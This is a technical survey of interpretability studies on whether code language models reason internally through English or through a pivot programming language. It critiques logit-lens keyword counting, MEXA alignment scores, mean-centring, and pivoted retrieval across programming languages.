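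The argument names are much more ambiguous. `range(start, end)` is ordinary Python, and programmers often give a variable the same name as the argument. The middle layers might contain the most typical Python call, which the later layers adapt to the program at hand. A model could do that without any English. Python's documentation also uses names such as `start` and `iterable`, and `iterable` is hardly an everyday English word. The steering vector only partly matches the documentation, which calls the second argument of `range` `stop` rather than `end`, though `end` is a common variable name.

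A test on Baichuan-2, whose middle layers favour Chinese, could separate English from Python. If those layers decoded to the Chinese word for "and" at the commas in a Python list, the model would be continuing the list in a natural language. If they still decoded to `and`, that would suggest the word came from Python's keyword or from the English that surrounds code in any model's training data. Wu and colleagues used Baichuan-2 only on ordinary text.

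Counting many words would be more reliable than counting one. *Language Defaults Before Content* did this with English function words, and on the same prompts the lens and patching both showed the English phase starting at layer 16 of Gemma. For Python, the list would include words such as "the", "of" and "which" but exclude every keyword, such as "in", "is" and "with". Kargaran and colleagues made a similar separation in studying translation between programming languages, but nobody has combined this separation with patching on Python.

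A researcher could test argument names by rewriting the function definitions. Suppose a program defines a function with the French argument names `debut` and `fin`. If the middle layers still decode to "start" before a call, the model has gone from the name to something like its English meaning. If they decode to `debut`, the model may only be copying the name from the definition. Swapping the names, so that `start` refers to the end of the range, would test whether the decoded word depends on the argument's name or on what the argument does.

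### Reasoning about Python in Japanese

The English in these readings could also come from the prompt, since MBPP, like most collections of code, describes its exercises in English. One could check this by giving the instruction in another language and decoding the same code again. No study covered here does exactly that, but *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) comes close.

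Jinnai compared three models with 8 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before they answer. Qwen-3 is from the Chinese company Alibaba. Swallow is Qwen-3 after further training on a large amount of Japanese text, and is different from the older Swallow built on Llama-2. CAT-Thinking is the newer Swallow after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for reasoning in Japanese. The table shows how often the written reasoning contained Japanese on three sets of Python exercises. Reasoning counted as containing Japanese if it had at least one character of hiragana, a script that Japanese uses and Chinese doesn't.

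| Exercises | Qwen-3 | Swallow | CAT-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| HumanEval | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| JHumanEval, a Japanese translation of HumanEval | 43% | 61% | 100% |

Even with exercises in Japanese, more than half of Qwen-3's reasoning contained no hiragana. The 25% for Swallow on HumanEval may be due to the prompt, which ends with an instruction in Japanese in the version printed in the paper, although Jinnai lists HumanEval among the tasks with English instructions.

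To look beyond the visible text, Jinnai applied the logit lens to 50 HumanEval prompts and measured how strongly each layer favored non-English tokens over English ones. In the last six layers, this measure was 0.55 higher in CAT-Thinking than in Swallow. For scale, CAT-Thinking reached about 1 at the final layer. In the middle layers, 40% to 70% of the way through the network, the difference was only 0.03.

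Jinnai concludes that reasoning in Japanese is more than a surface effect, because CAT-Thinking favors non-English tokens from fairly early layers. Comparing it with Swallow on HumanEval suggests the more limited conclusion that the training that changed the language of the visible reasoning mostly affected the final layers. The two models differ greatly there but little in the middle layers.

Jinnai couldn't separate Japanese from Chinese because the two languages share many characters, which limits what the measurement can show about code. In one science question that was inspected, many Chinese tokens appeared in Qwen-3 and Swallow. Qwen-3 may therefore resemble Baichuan-2, with Chinese in its middle layers before it produces English text.

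The lens was also limited to the first token of the reasoning, long before the model wrote any Python. In CAT-Thinking, that token often belongs to a stock phrase. In 31% of its HumanEval reasoning, the model began by asking whether it was permitted to solve the problem, a habit that Jinnai attributes to a reward for reaching a minimum length. For those exercises, the lens shows only how the model begins a stock phrase, not how it represents a loop. To study the code itself, a researcher could put the same unfinished program after an English instruction and a Japanese one, then decode the state before the same Python token.

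### Names in the finished code

CAT-Thinking's programs look like ordinary Python. For an MBPP exercise about finding the first repeated character in a string, it reasoned in Japanese and then named its variables `seen` and `ch`, neither of which the prompt had supplied.

In *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts*, Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026) studied such choices on a larger scale. They had native speakers correct machine translations of 230 Python and 230 Java tasks into Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian, then gave the tasks to three models from 2024. The identifiers in the resulting programs were almost always English, whatever the language of the prompt, but the language of the comments varied more. With Hindi prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote English comments in 30.6% of its Python programs and Hindi comments in 0.9%, while with Chinese prompts it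 wrote Chinese comments more often than English ones.

The English identifiers have an obvious source, however. Every prompt included the first line of the function, with the English name and arguments that the automatic tests required. To see how much this mattered, Afrin and colleagues tested two kinds of prompt on Python tasks. In one, they translated the first line into Italian. In the other, they left it in English and told the model to write comments and identifiers in Italian.

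| Model | Italian first line: all names Italian | Italian first line: mixed names | English first line and instruction: all names Italian | English first line and instruction: mixed names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 10% | 29% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92% | 8% | 18% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 58% | 14% | 73% |

The paper describes a sample of 100 tasks, but its percentages fit about 50 per condition, so small differences mean little. The main effect is large enough to be credible even with the smaller sample. When the first line was in Italian, two of the three models wrote nearly everything in Italian, so the prompt explains most of the English in the main experiment, rather than a fixed preference in the model. Names that mixed Italian and English often kept technical words such as "wrapper" and "output" in English.

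For Chinese and Hindi, programmers' habits are a better explanation than the one Afrin and colleagues suggest, which is that programming languages don't support the necessary characters. Python 3 and Java both accept identifiers in Chinese characters and Devanagari, but identifiers in public code are mostly English even where the comments aren't.

These results don't show which language, if any, the middle layers use. A model that represented a counter in no language would still name it `count` if programmers usually do. And a model that went through English could translate `count` into `conteggio` in its last layers, as Llama-2 appears to do when it goes from "flower" to the Chinese word.

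The test scores are also hard to connect to the four accounts. If a model first translated every instruction into English, we might expect English prompts to do best, because translation can lose information. On the Python tasks, all three models scored higher with Chinese prompts than with English ones. GPT-4o mini passed 30.0% with Chinese prompts and 23.4% with English. But the advantage did not appear on a second benchmark of whole Python classes, and in Java, Claude scored lower with Chinese than with English.

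In one Python task, the program written from the Chinese prompt collected its results in a set, which removes duplicates, and passed. The program written from the English prompt used a list and failed. The instruction's language seems to have affected the choice of algorithm, which would be surprising if both prompts produced the same English representation inside the model. But translating a prompt also rewords it, and rewording an English prompt can change the program too. Without several English versions of each task, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to Chinese.

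## What appears when a model translates between programming languages?

Kargaran and colleagues had models translate code from one programming language into another. The prompts contained code and the names of the two languages but no instructions, which removed one obvious source of English. English words still dominated the middle layers. But many of those words are also keywords in the programming languages being translated, and the researchers' counting method strongly favors English.

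### Forty-two directions

The code comes from GeeksforGeeks, a website that publishes programming problems with solutions in up to seven languages: C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python. Solutions to the same problem have the same structure in every language, so researchers can match them piece by piece. Kargaran and colleagues kept 581 snippets available in all seven languages. A model can translate each language into the other six, which makes 42 directions and up to 24,402 translations.

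Each prompt began with four short pairs of code showing the same thing in both languages. For Java to Python, one pair was `String message = "";` and `message = ""`, and another was an empty method in each language. The prompt then gave a fifth piece of Java for the model to translate into Python. Neither model had been trained to follow instructions, so the examples had to show what the task was.

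After each prediction, the researchers replaced the model's token with the one from the reference translation. This kept the two texts aligned even when the model wrote, for example, a `while` loop where the reference had a `for` loop. The method still counts that `while` as a miss, even if the loop would have worked. It also means the model predicts each later token from a correct beginning. By the last layer, both models usually ranked the expected token first, which the researchers take as a sign that the models completely understood the task. That conclusion seems too strong, since much of a translation consists of variable names the model can copy and brackets it can predict from the line before.

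The two models were CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, a general model that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens of text and code. The 22 keyword lists covered languages besides the source and target, such as Ruby and Go, so an intermediate step in a third language could have appeared in the results.

### From Java to Rust

The paper illustrates the method with the Java-to-Rust loop described earlier. Rust is not one of the seven languages, so the example doesn't contribute to the measured results.

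The Java line, `for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++)`, spells out a starting value, a test and a step. Like its Rust translation, it contains no word for the range that the model could have copied, yet CodeLlama's middle layers decoded to several:

| Decoded token | Keyword or built-in name in | Use in a loop from 0 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| `range` | Python, Go | `range(0, 10)` in Python |
| `until` | Ruby, Lua | `0 until 10` in Scala and Kotlin |
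| `through` | none of these | "0 through 9" in English |
| `interval` | none of these | a description in English |
| `ten` | none of these | the number 10 in English |

The word `ten` is the best evidence for English. Java and Rust both write the number in digits, and no common programming language has `ten` as a keyword. Like the "flower" that appeared when Llama-2 translated French into Chinese, `ten` is an English word that belongs to neither the source nor the target language.

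In Scala and Kotlin, `0 until 10` is ordinary code for this range, ending at 9, so CodeLlama could have learned the word in this position from English or from Scala. A list of reserved words would miss this use because both languages define `until` in a library and don't reserve it. The list would instead assign the word to languages such as Ruby, where it starts a loop that repeats until a condition holds.

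At the position where Rust's two dots belong, `until` and `through` appeared in earlier layers or with lower probabilities. "0 until 10" normally leaves out the 10, while "0 through 10" includes it and would correspond to Rust's `..=`. If the later layers had only `through`, the model would write the wrong loop. The model must therefore carry the information in Java's `i < 10` in some other form, or retrieve it from the Java line again through attention. This fits a concept space near several English words somewhat better than it fits translation through one of them.

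A single loop can't show how often the decoded words fit the code. Schut and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the English words matched what the model went on to write. Kargaran and colleagues did no such check in their large measurement, so they would have counted an irrelevant English word the same as `until`.

### The results by layer

In the first half of both networks, neither English words nor programming keywords had any noticeable probability. Around layer 15 of 32, the probabilities of English words, programming keywords and the expected token all rose sharply. The keywords led at first, but the expected token then overtook them and kept rising until the final layers, while the keywords declined.

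The sequence resembles the one that Wendler and colleagues found in Llama-2, but parts of it have simpler explanations. The empty first half is weak evidence about what those layers compute, because lens readings from early layers can be poorly calibrated. Gurgurov and colleagues limited their lens analysis to the last ten layers partly for this reason. The decline at the end is partly arithmetic, since once the expected token has a probability of 0.9, the probabilities of all the others must add up to 0.1.

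The keywords' early lead is measured by comparing a whole list of words with one token. Suppose the expected token has a probability of 0.2 and six English words have 0.05 each. If the English words' probabilities are added together, English leads by 0.3 to 0.2, even though the expected token is four times as probable as any single English word.

English scored highest overall, followed by the keywords of all programming languages taken together. Among individual programming languages, the output language came first, then C++ and C#. The output language has an advantage because its keywords are often the correct next token. For example, when the next token in a Python translation is `def`, predicting it correctly also raises Python's score.

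The input language had less influence than C++ and C#, although its keywords were in the prompt. If the lens mainly picked up words the model had just read, the input language should have had more influence. Similarly, the French words in Wendler and colleagues' translation task were absent from the lens output.

In CodeLlama, the probability of the expected token climbed gradually, while in Llama 3.1 it rose slowly and then jumped in the last three layers. CodeLlama's extra training on code could explain this difference, but so could the models' different vocabularies and amounts of training text.

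More importantly, the kind of English word that ranked high changed across the layers. In CodeLlama, English words ranked high throughout the network, but in the first half they were mostly words that none of the listed programming languages uses as a keyword. In the second half, more and more of them were words that English shares with programming languages. In Llama 3.1, these shared words reached an average reciprocal rank of 0.7 at layer 23. A shared word would reach that average if it ranked first at 40% of positions and second at the rest.

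In CodeLlama, words that belong only to English are most prominent where their probabilities are close to zero and the lens is least reliable. Where English words have substantial probabilities, more of them could just as well be code.

### How one `while` counts

All seven languages in the translation task have the keyword `while`. *Compressed code* (Siniaev, Chelombitko and Komissarov, 2026) compiles keyword lists for eleven programming languages and React, a JavaScript library. Ten of the twelve lists include `while`, so a single decoded `while` checked against those lists and an English dictionary would count eleven times. PLDB, a database of programming languages, lists `while` as a keyword in 50 of 120 languages and `until` in 17.

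Consider a translation from Java to Python in which the next correct token is a variable called `total`. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each column shows what one of the study's scores would receive if it added up matching tokens:

| Decoded token | English | English without keywords | All programming languages | Java | Python | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `while`, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
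| `until`, 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `total`, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `elif`, 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

English ranks first at 0.55, but 0.45 of that comes from words that are also programming keywords. The other 0.10 comes from `total`, which is the correct next token and so isn't a detour.

Most variable names and punctuation are not in the programming lists, and a name like `arr2` is not in the English list either. But programmers often name variables with English words such as `total` or `left`, which are in an English dictionary. A model that copies such a name from the Java code can therefore raise the English score without using English as an intermediate step.

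The stricter score leaves out English words that are also keywords, but it can still be too high because it counts variable names. It can also be too low because it discards `until`, a Ruby keyword, even when the model uses the word in its English sense.

Overlap with English vocabulary is a smaller problem in studies of human languages. Schut and colleagues reported that about a fifth of their 75 English test words were spelled the same in Dutch, and about a fifth in French, whereas most of Python's keywords are English words. Kargaran and colleagues acknowledge the overlap in their main conclusion, that the concept space is "closer to English (including PL keywords)". The claim is considerably stronger without the parenthesis. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) summarise Kargaran and colleagues as concluding that English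 remains the implicit pivot in code models.

### Long lists and short ones

An English dictionary has a further advantage over any keyword list, which is its length. According to *BigTranslate* (2023), the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary of the original LLaMA, which CodeLlama largely inherited, are mostly English and Latin. Suppose a quarter of them are English dictionary words. Ten tokens drawn at random would then include at least one English word 94% of the time:

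$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 0.94$$

Siniaev and colleagues' twelve lists contain 276 different keywords. Even if every keyword were a single token in this vocabulary, ten random tokens would include a keyword only about 8% of the time. Their average reciprocal rank would be about 0.46 for English and 0.02 for the keywords.

A long list of English words could by itself explain why English words ranked high much more often than programming keywords in the first half of the layers. However, early-layer readings aren't random draws, and the true share of English words may not be a quarter.

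The same problem affects the comparison between programming languages. Siniaev and colleagues counted how many keywords in each language are single tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, the condition that Kargaran and colleagues also applied. These are the results for the seven languages in the translation task:

| Language | Keywords | Single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| C# | 77 | 75 |
| C++ | 93 | 68 |
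| PHP | 62 | 53 |
| Java | 51 | 46 |
| JavaScript | 46 | 44 |
| C | 59 | 42 |
| Python | 35 | 34 |

Kargaran and colleagues' lists also include built-in names, so their totals will differ. But if every keyword were equally likely to appear, C# and C++, which ranked just behind the output language, would each get about twice as many matches as Python.

Overlap between the keyword lists also helps C++, because it kept all 32 of C's original keywords. Any of these that a model correctly writes in a C program also counts toward C++. Six of the seven languages, all but Python, also share much of C's syntax. In 30 of the 42 directions, both languages are among those six, so the averages mostly describe translation between related languages.

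The length of a language's keyword list doesn't fully explain the results. The 22 languages appear to include Visual Basic, which has more than 200 keywords but did not come out on top. Its keywords are capitalized, as in `While`, which makes them different tokens from the lower-case words that most other languages use. A long list helps only if it contains tokens that the model is likely to produce. The order of C++ and C# also varied. In Kargaran and colleagues' results, C++ was the leading individual language in CodeLlama on both measures, while in Llama 3.1 C# led by probability and C++ by rank.

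The single-token requirement makes it even harder to tell the languages apart. Keywords that are also everyday words, such as `return` and `with`, usually have their own token because they are common in ordinary text. More specialised keywords are more likely to be split into several tokens. For example, Llama 3.1 has no single token for C++'s `static_cast` or Java's `instanceof`. The filter therefore tends to remove the keywords that would identify a language most clearly and keep those that are also English words.

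The paper doesn't control for list size, and its only appendix extends the neuron results to more languages. Two measurements that don't use keyword lists do support the special position of C#. The hidden states for C# aligned best overall with those of the other languages, and the researchers had trouble finding neurons that mattered only for C#. Python's low keyword score doesn't rule it out as an intermediate language, because its keyword list is so short and so few of its keywords are distinctive.

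### A matched test

A fairer test would give every language the same number of chances to match. Trinley and colleagues did this for human languages by looking for the same concepts in all 13 languages they studied, and applied a probability threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. Kargaran and colleagues suggest a similar approach for code, using a dictionary that links keywords to each other and to their English equivalents. They note that this isn't always feasible, because some keywords have no direct English meaning and others correspond to several tokens.

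A researcher could still run a small version of this test using the keyword that introduces a second condition. Java and C# write `else if`, Python writes `elif`, Ruby writes `elsif` and PHP accepts `elseif`, while an English speaker might say "otherwise". Siniaev and colleagues report that the Python, Ruby and PHP forms are all single tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary. The researcher could have the model translate such a condition from Java to C# and read the middle layers just before the second condition. If `elif` ranked highest there, that would be evidence of a detour through Python, while "otherwise" would point to English. A plain `else` would be consistent with almost any explanation.

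The same could be done for an empty value, which is `null` in Java and C#, `None` in Python, `nil` in Ruby and `nullptr` in C++. The English candidate would have to be "nothing", since "none" is too close to the Python keyword. A few dozen such sets would be enough to compare the languages without giving C# twice as many chances as Python, although common words would still have an advantage over rare ones.

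Subtracting each word's average at positions where it doesn't belong would correct for that, as it would for `and` in Python lists. Some keywords are probable even when there is nothing to translate. When Siniaev and colleagues gave base versions of Qwen2.5 no prompt at all, the models assigned between 11% and 14% of their probability to the 276 keywords, and `import` was the most probable. Those figures come from the final layer, so the baseline in the middle layers could be quite different.

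Renaming the variables would remove the remaining source of false English. If replacing `total` with `v1` in every version of a program lowered the English score, the names had contributed to that score. Any comments in the snippets would need similar treatment.

Diera and colleagues tested whether shared vocabulary explains how close code in eleven programming languages lies to English problem descriptions inside three code models. They ranked the languages by how many words their programs share with the descriptions, splitting compound names into their parts, then repeated the ranking without common English words and programming keywords. Java ranked first before this filtering and remained high after it, yet its hidden states were among the farthest from the English descriptions. Shared vocabulary therefore doesn't explain that measure of closeness, but it is much more likely to affect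 the results of the logit lens, which reads hidden states as words.

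## Is one programming language the hub for the others?

Researchers have proposed at least three candidates for the hub language. C# ranks first when they match the hidden states of translated programs, and Go ranks first when they average the similarity between whole languages. Models default to Python more often than to any other language, and Python also helps them learn other languages. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model could default to Python when writing code without using Python as an intermediate step when it translates Java into Rust.

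### C# and the MEXA score

Kargaran and colleagues' lens readings favoured C++ and C#, but those languages have long keyword lists. The researchers also computed MEXA scores, which don't depend on keywords. They ran the 581 GeeksforGeeks snippets through both models and averaged the hidden states of each snippet's tokens to get one vector for each snippet in each language at each layer. They gave later tokens more weight because those tokens carry more context.

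For two languages, let $c_{ij}$ be the cosine between snippet $i$ in the first and snippet $j$ in the second. MEXA is the fraction of the $n$ snippets whose two versions match each other better than either matches any other snippet:

$$\text{MEXA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left(c_{ii} > \max_{j\neq i}\{c_{ij},\, c_{ji}\}\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented example with three programs:

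| | C# sum | C# sort | C# search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java sum | **0.95** | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Java sort | 0.93 | **0.94** | 0.96 |
| Java search | 0.90 | 0.92 | **0.97** |

The summing program passes because 0.95 is the highest value in its row and its column. The search program passes with 0.97. The sorting program fails because the Java version is closer to the C# search (0.96) than to the C# sort (0.94). The score is therefore 2/3.

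If the cosines were random, each program would pass with probability $1/(2n-1)$, since its cosine would have to be the largest of the $2n-1$ values in its row and column. That is one in five for three programs and one in 1,161 for 581. In the second-to-last layer, Kargaran and colleagues found an average of about 0.9, which can't be luck. But the variable names and comments that the translations share could explain part of it.

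C# had the best scores overall in both models, but its lead over C, C++ and Java was minimal. Python aligned least with the other languages. JavaScript was the best match for both Python and PHP, so even on this measure C# wasn't the closest match for every language.

The choice of languages also helped C#. Most of its comparisons were with languages that share C's syntax, while Python had no close relative in the set. The MEXA score for a pair such as Java and C# is also the same in either direction, because exchanging the two languages only swaps the rows and columns of the table. A high score therefore can't show that one language serves as a step on the way to the other.

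### Go in the middle of 19 languages

Yun, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Language Boundaries*, compared more languages but used an embedding model rather than the hidden states of a code generator. They had GPT-4o write 100 snippets in each of 19 languages for each of 21 features, such as loops, exceptions and class definitions. The embedding model turned each snippet into a single vector, and the researchers combined these into one vector per language.

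Go had the highest average similarity to the other languages, at 0.39. Java followed at 0.38, and Haskell came last at 0.17. The paper defines similarity as $(1+\cos)/2$, but that formula can't produce these numbers. The cosines among 19 vectors can't average less than −1/18, so the similarities would have to average at least 0.47, and even Go's average is lower. The researchers must have rescaled the values further. Rescaling may not have changed the order of the languages, but a lead of 0.01 is weak evidence that Go is a hub.

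Yun and colleagues also tested Go as a written intermediate step. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B translated 164 Python programs into other languages, either directly or through a third language. It continued only after the intermediate program passed its tests. Translating through Go raised the share of correct translations by 4.0 percentage points on average, and translating through Java raised it by 3.4, so they called Go the best intermediary.

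Those averages cover different target languages, because a language can't be an intermediate step on the way to itself. Go's average includes translation into Java, where the direct score was unusually low and Go added 10 points. On the four targets that both languages could serve, Java did better:

| Target | Direct | Through Go | Through Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 87.8% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| JavaScript | 87.8% | 89.6% | 92.1% |
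| PHP | 86.0% | 89.6% | 90.2% |
| Ruby | 89.0% | 92.7% | 97.0% |

The average gain here is 4.1 points for Java and 2.4 for Go. Testing the intermediate program may account for some of both gains, since it stops certain errors before the second translation. The model writes out the intermediate program, so these results are consistent with any account of what happens in its middle layers.

### Python as the default

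If a prompt doesn't name a language, most models write Python. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models benchmark tasks that left the language open, and found a strong preference for Python. None of the models was newer than 2024. They were also asked to write initial code for five projects that suit Python badly, such as a low-latency trading platform. Python was still the dominant choice in 58% of cases, and no model used Rust.

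The researchers also asked the models to rank the best languages for the same projects, but the rankings only weakly predicted which languages the models then used. AI agents' preference for TypeScript on GitHub suggests that defaults can also depend on the setting.

Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Language Confusion*, studied cases where models write code in the wrong language, rather than cases where they are free to choose one. In one example, the prompt asked for a Java function and supplied the start of a Java class, but CodeLlama 13B wrote Python. Across 13 target languages, the share of programs in the right language ranged from 74% for StarCoder2 15B to 98% for Qwen2.5 14B.

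Python was the most common wrong language for five of the ten models that Moumoula and colleagues tested, so their description of it as a "universal attractor" is an overstatement. Java was the most common for four models and JavaScript for one. Java made up 58% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong-language programs. The exercises also came from collections originally written for Python, so the models may have seen Python solutions to some of them.

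On another set of exercises, whose prompts contained explicit language keywords, seven of the ten models used the right language more than 99% of the time. In translation, where the prompt names two languages, all ten exceeded 98%. The confusion results show which language a model writes when the instruction influences it too weakly. They give no sign that every program passes through an internal Python version, a step that would occur whether or not the prompt said "Rust".

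The default language is also easy to change. When CodeLlama's weights were stored at lower precision, the language it most often used by mistake changed from Java (37% of wrong-language programs) to Python (71%). Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, deliberately changed the default in three code models by adding a vector to the hidden states. This made the chosen language much more frequent under neutral prompts, and often even when the prompt requested the other language. The preference looks more like a setting for the output than a stage in working out the program, since one added vector can shift it.

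### Python as a training partner

Python might still be a hub in the sense that learning it helps a model with all the other languages. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, tested this with pairs of languages. They trained each model either twice on the same 64 billion tokens of one language, or once on those tokens and once on 64 billion tokens of a second language. They then measured the model's loss on the first language, which is how badly it predicted new code in that language.

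Adding Python lowered the loss for all six other languages. Python itself improved only with Java as its partner and got slightly worse with the other five. This asymmetry is what one would expect of a hub, but Python wasn't always the best partner. It helped JavaScript, C# and Go more than any other language did, yet it helped Java least. Java's loss fell by 6% with Python and by more than 20% with C#. (The paper's table prints some of the losses under the wrong languages, but its percentages agree with the text.)

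Part of each gain may come from replacing repeated code with new code, whatever the language. That wouldn't explain why Python gained so little, though Python may differ in how much it benefits from a second pass over the same code.

A second experiment comes closer to showing an internal pivot. Yang and colleagues built a training set in which each program appeared in Python and in one of six other languages, so the data never paired Java with Go. Models that saw the two versions joined together translated better between the six other languages than models that saw the same material shuffled. The researchers suggest that Python acts as an implicit bridge, so that the model translates Java to Go by combining Java to Python with Python to Go.

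The result fits that explanation, but it would also follow if the pairs had taught the model a shared representation not tied to any language. Such a representation, learned from Java–Python and Python–Go pairs, would connect Java with Go too. The researchers made Python the bridge in the data, and training the same models on pairs centred on C# instead would show whether Python contributes anything of its own.

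### Unrelated programs with similar states

Diera and colleagues revisited the question in September 2026, arguing that anisotropy and program length had distorted the earlier comparisons. They studied CodeLlama 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and StarEncoder, a much smaller model that encodes code but doesn't generate it. For each of 961 competitive programming problems, they kept the shortest accepted solution in each language, which gave 7,735 programs in 11 languages. They then averaged the hidden states over each program's tokens.

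Randomly paired programs had very similar states in every layer, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.74 in CodeLlama, 0.84 in Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 in StarEncoder.

The other problem was that similarity varied with program length. The average solution had 279 characters in Python and 1,705 in Rust. Languages with very different lengths had less similar average states, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.49 in size, depending on the model and layer. The correlation between a language's average program length and its similarity to English was far stronger, peaking at 0.88 in CodeLlama and 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder. In that layer of Qwen2.5-Coder, average length nearly determined how close a language seemed to English. StarEncoder showed no such dependence.

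To correct for these effects, the researchers subtracted the average state from every state (mean-centring) and kept only programs of 200 to 800 characters. The length limits reduced the ratio between the languages' longest and shortest average program lengths from 6.1 to 1.6, but they kept 75% of the C++ programs and only 23% of the Rust ones. Because the limits apply to each program separately, the languages no longer cover the same problems. A problem that takes 300 characters in C# is probably easier than one that takes 300 in Python, so some of the remaining differences between languages could come from differences between the problems.

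They compared the languages halfway through each network, partly because *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2025) had found the most language-independent representations in the middle layers. Python and Ruby were close together in all three models. C and C++ were close in StarEncoder and Qwen2.5-Coder but less so in CodeLlama. No language was consistently close to all the others.

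### Centring can hide a centre

The absence of a central language follows partly from the arithmetic. Let $\mu_a$ be the average state of language $a$ after centring, and $n_a$ the number of its programs. Centring forces the weighted sum of these averages to be zero. Taking the dot product of that sum with any one language's average $\mu_b$ gives:

$$\sum_{a \neq b} n_a\, \mu_a \cdot \mu_b = -n_b \lVert \mu_b \rVert^2$$

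The right-hand side is negative unless $\mu_b$ is zero, so every language has a negative cosine with at least one other. On this measure, no language can be close to all the others, whatever the model.

Suppose the average states are (10, 2) for Java, (10, 0) for C# and (10, −2) for Python, with equally many programs in each, so that C# is exactly in the middle. The raw cosine is 0.98 between C# and each of the others, and 0.92 between Java and Python. Subtracting the overall average, (10, 0), changes Java to (0, 2), Python to (0, −2) and C# to (0, 0), which has no direction and therefore no cosine. The cosines after subtraction can't show that C# is in the middle. Distances between the averages still would, and they would be a better test of whether Go or C# lies in the middle.

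The comparison with English has a different weakness. After both corrections, Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript lay closest to English in all three models, while Java, C, C++ and Go lay farthest away. The remaining differences in length don't explain this, since the C++ programs were the shortest of all within the limits. But the researchers compared each program with randomly chosen problem descriptions, so nearly every pair consisted of a program and a text about something else. For independent random pairs of a program $x$ and a description $e$, the expected cosine depends only on two averages:

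$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(x, e)] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}\right] \cdot \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{e}{\lVert e \rVert}\right]$$

This measures how much Ruby code in general resembles problem descriptions in general. Ruby could score well because it uses few braces and semicolons, even if the model linked each Java program to its own description just as strongly.

### Does anisotropy undermine MEXA?

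Diera and colleagues criticize too broadly when they include the MEXA results among the findings that anisotropy could have distorted. Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, designed the score with this problem in mind. It only compares cosines within a row or column, so lowering every cosine in the Java and C# table by 0.5 would leave the score at 2/3.

In the simplest case, each state is a large shared vector of length $M$ plus an individual part $d_i$ of length $D$ at right angles to it. The cosine between two states is then:

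$$c_{ij} = \frac{M^2 + d_i \cdot d_j}{M^2 + D^2}$$

A larger $M$ moves all the cosines closer to 1 but doesn't change their order, which depends only on $d_i \cdot d_j$. For the loops and sorting routines in the earlier anisotropy example, MEXA would be 1 both before and after centring.

In real hidden states, a few large directions can vary from program to program, as Holmström and colleagues found in text models, and one state can be the nearest neighbour of many others. These distortions will often lower MEXA because they can make a wrong program the closest match.

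Program length could raise the MEXA score, because a program that is unusually long in Java is usually long in C# too, which helps to pick out the right partner. Shared variable names have the same effect. Diera and colleagues didn't recompute MEXA on programs of similar length, so it is unclear how much of C#'s small lead would remain. They did find that, after both corrections, solutions to the same problem in different languages were more alike than solutions to different problems. That supports the basic MEXA finding that languages share something in the middle layers, but not the idea that C# has a special role.

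### Retrieval through a third language

Diera and colleagues then used a method they call pivoted retrieval to test how well each language works as an intermediate space. For example, the source could be Java, the target Rust and the candidate pivot Ruby.

1. The researchers set aside 100 problems with solutions in nine languages, including Java and Rust, for the test.
2. They compress the hidden states to 106 dimensions. Using other problems, they find the rotation that brings the Java states as close as possible to the Ruby states for the same problems, and another that does this for Rust.
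3. They apply the two rotations to the Java and Rust solutions of the test problems, which puts both sets in Ruby's coordinates.
4. For each Java solution, they rank the 100 Rust solutions by cosine and record the reciprocal rank of the one that solves the same problem.
5. They repeat this with each of the other possible pivots and rank the pivots by their average score.

Each rotation is the solution to what mathematicians call a Procrustes problem:

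$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert (A - \mu_L)R - (B - \mu_P) \rVert$$

The rows of $A$ are the states in language $L$, and the rows of $B$ are the states for the same problems in the pivot $P$. Their averages are $\mu_L$ and $\mu_P$. The condition $R^\top R = I$ allows rotations and reflections but no stretching, so the distances among the Java programs stay the same.

Suppose that, in two dimensions and after centring, a loop is at (1, 0) in Java and (0, 1) in Ruby, and a sorting routine is at (0, 1) in Java and (−1, 0) in Ruby. A quarter turn maps both Java programs onto their Ruby versions. The same turn moves a third Java program from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6), where its Ruby version should be if programs are arranged the same way in both languages. The test doesn't need that Ruby version, because it uses Ruby only for the coordinates in which it compares Java and Rust.

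For retrieval from English, the researchers rotate the problem descriptions and the target programs into the pivot's space in the same way. The table gives each pivot's average rank over the tasks and the three models, and the average length of its programs before length matching. Lower ranks are better, and an average pivot would rank 5 for retrieval between programming languages and 5.5 for retrieval from English.

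| Pivot | Between programming languages | From English to code | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 4.55 | 2.43 | 332 |
| Python | 5.90 | 3.23 | 279 |
| JavaScript | 4.43 | 4.31 | 995 |
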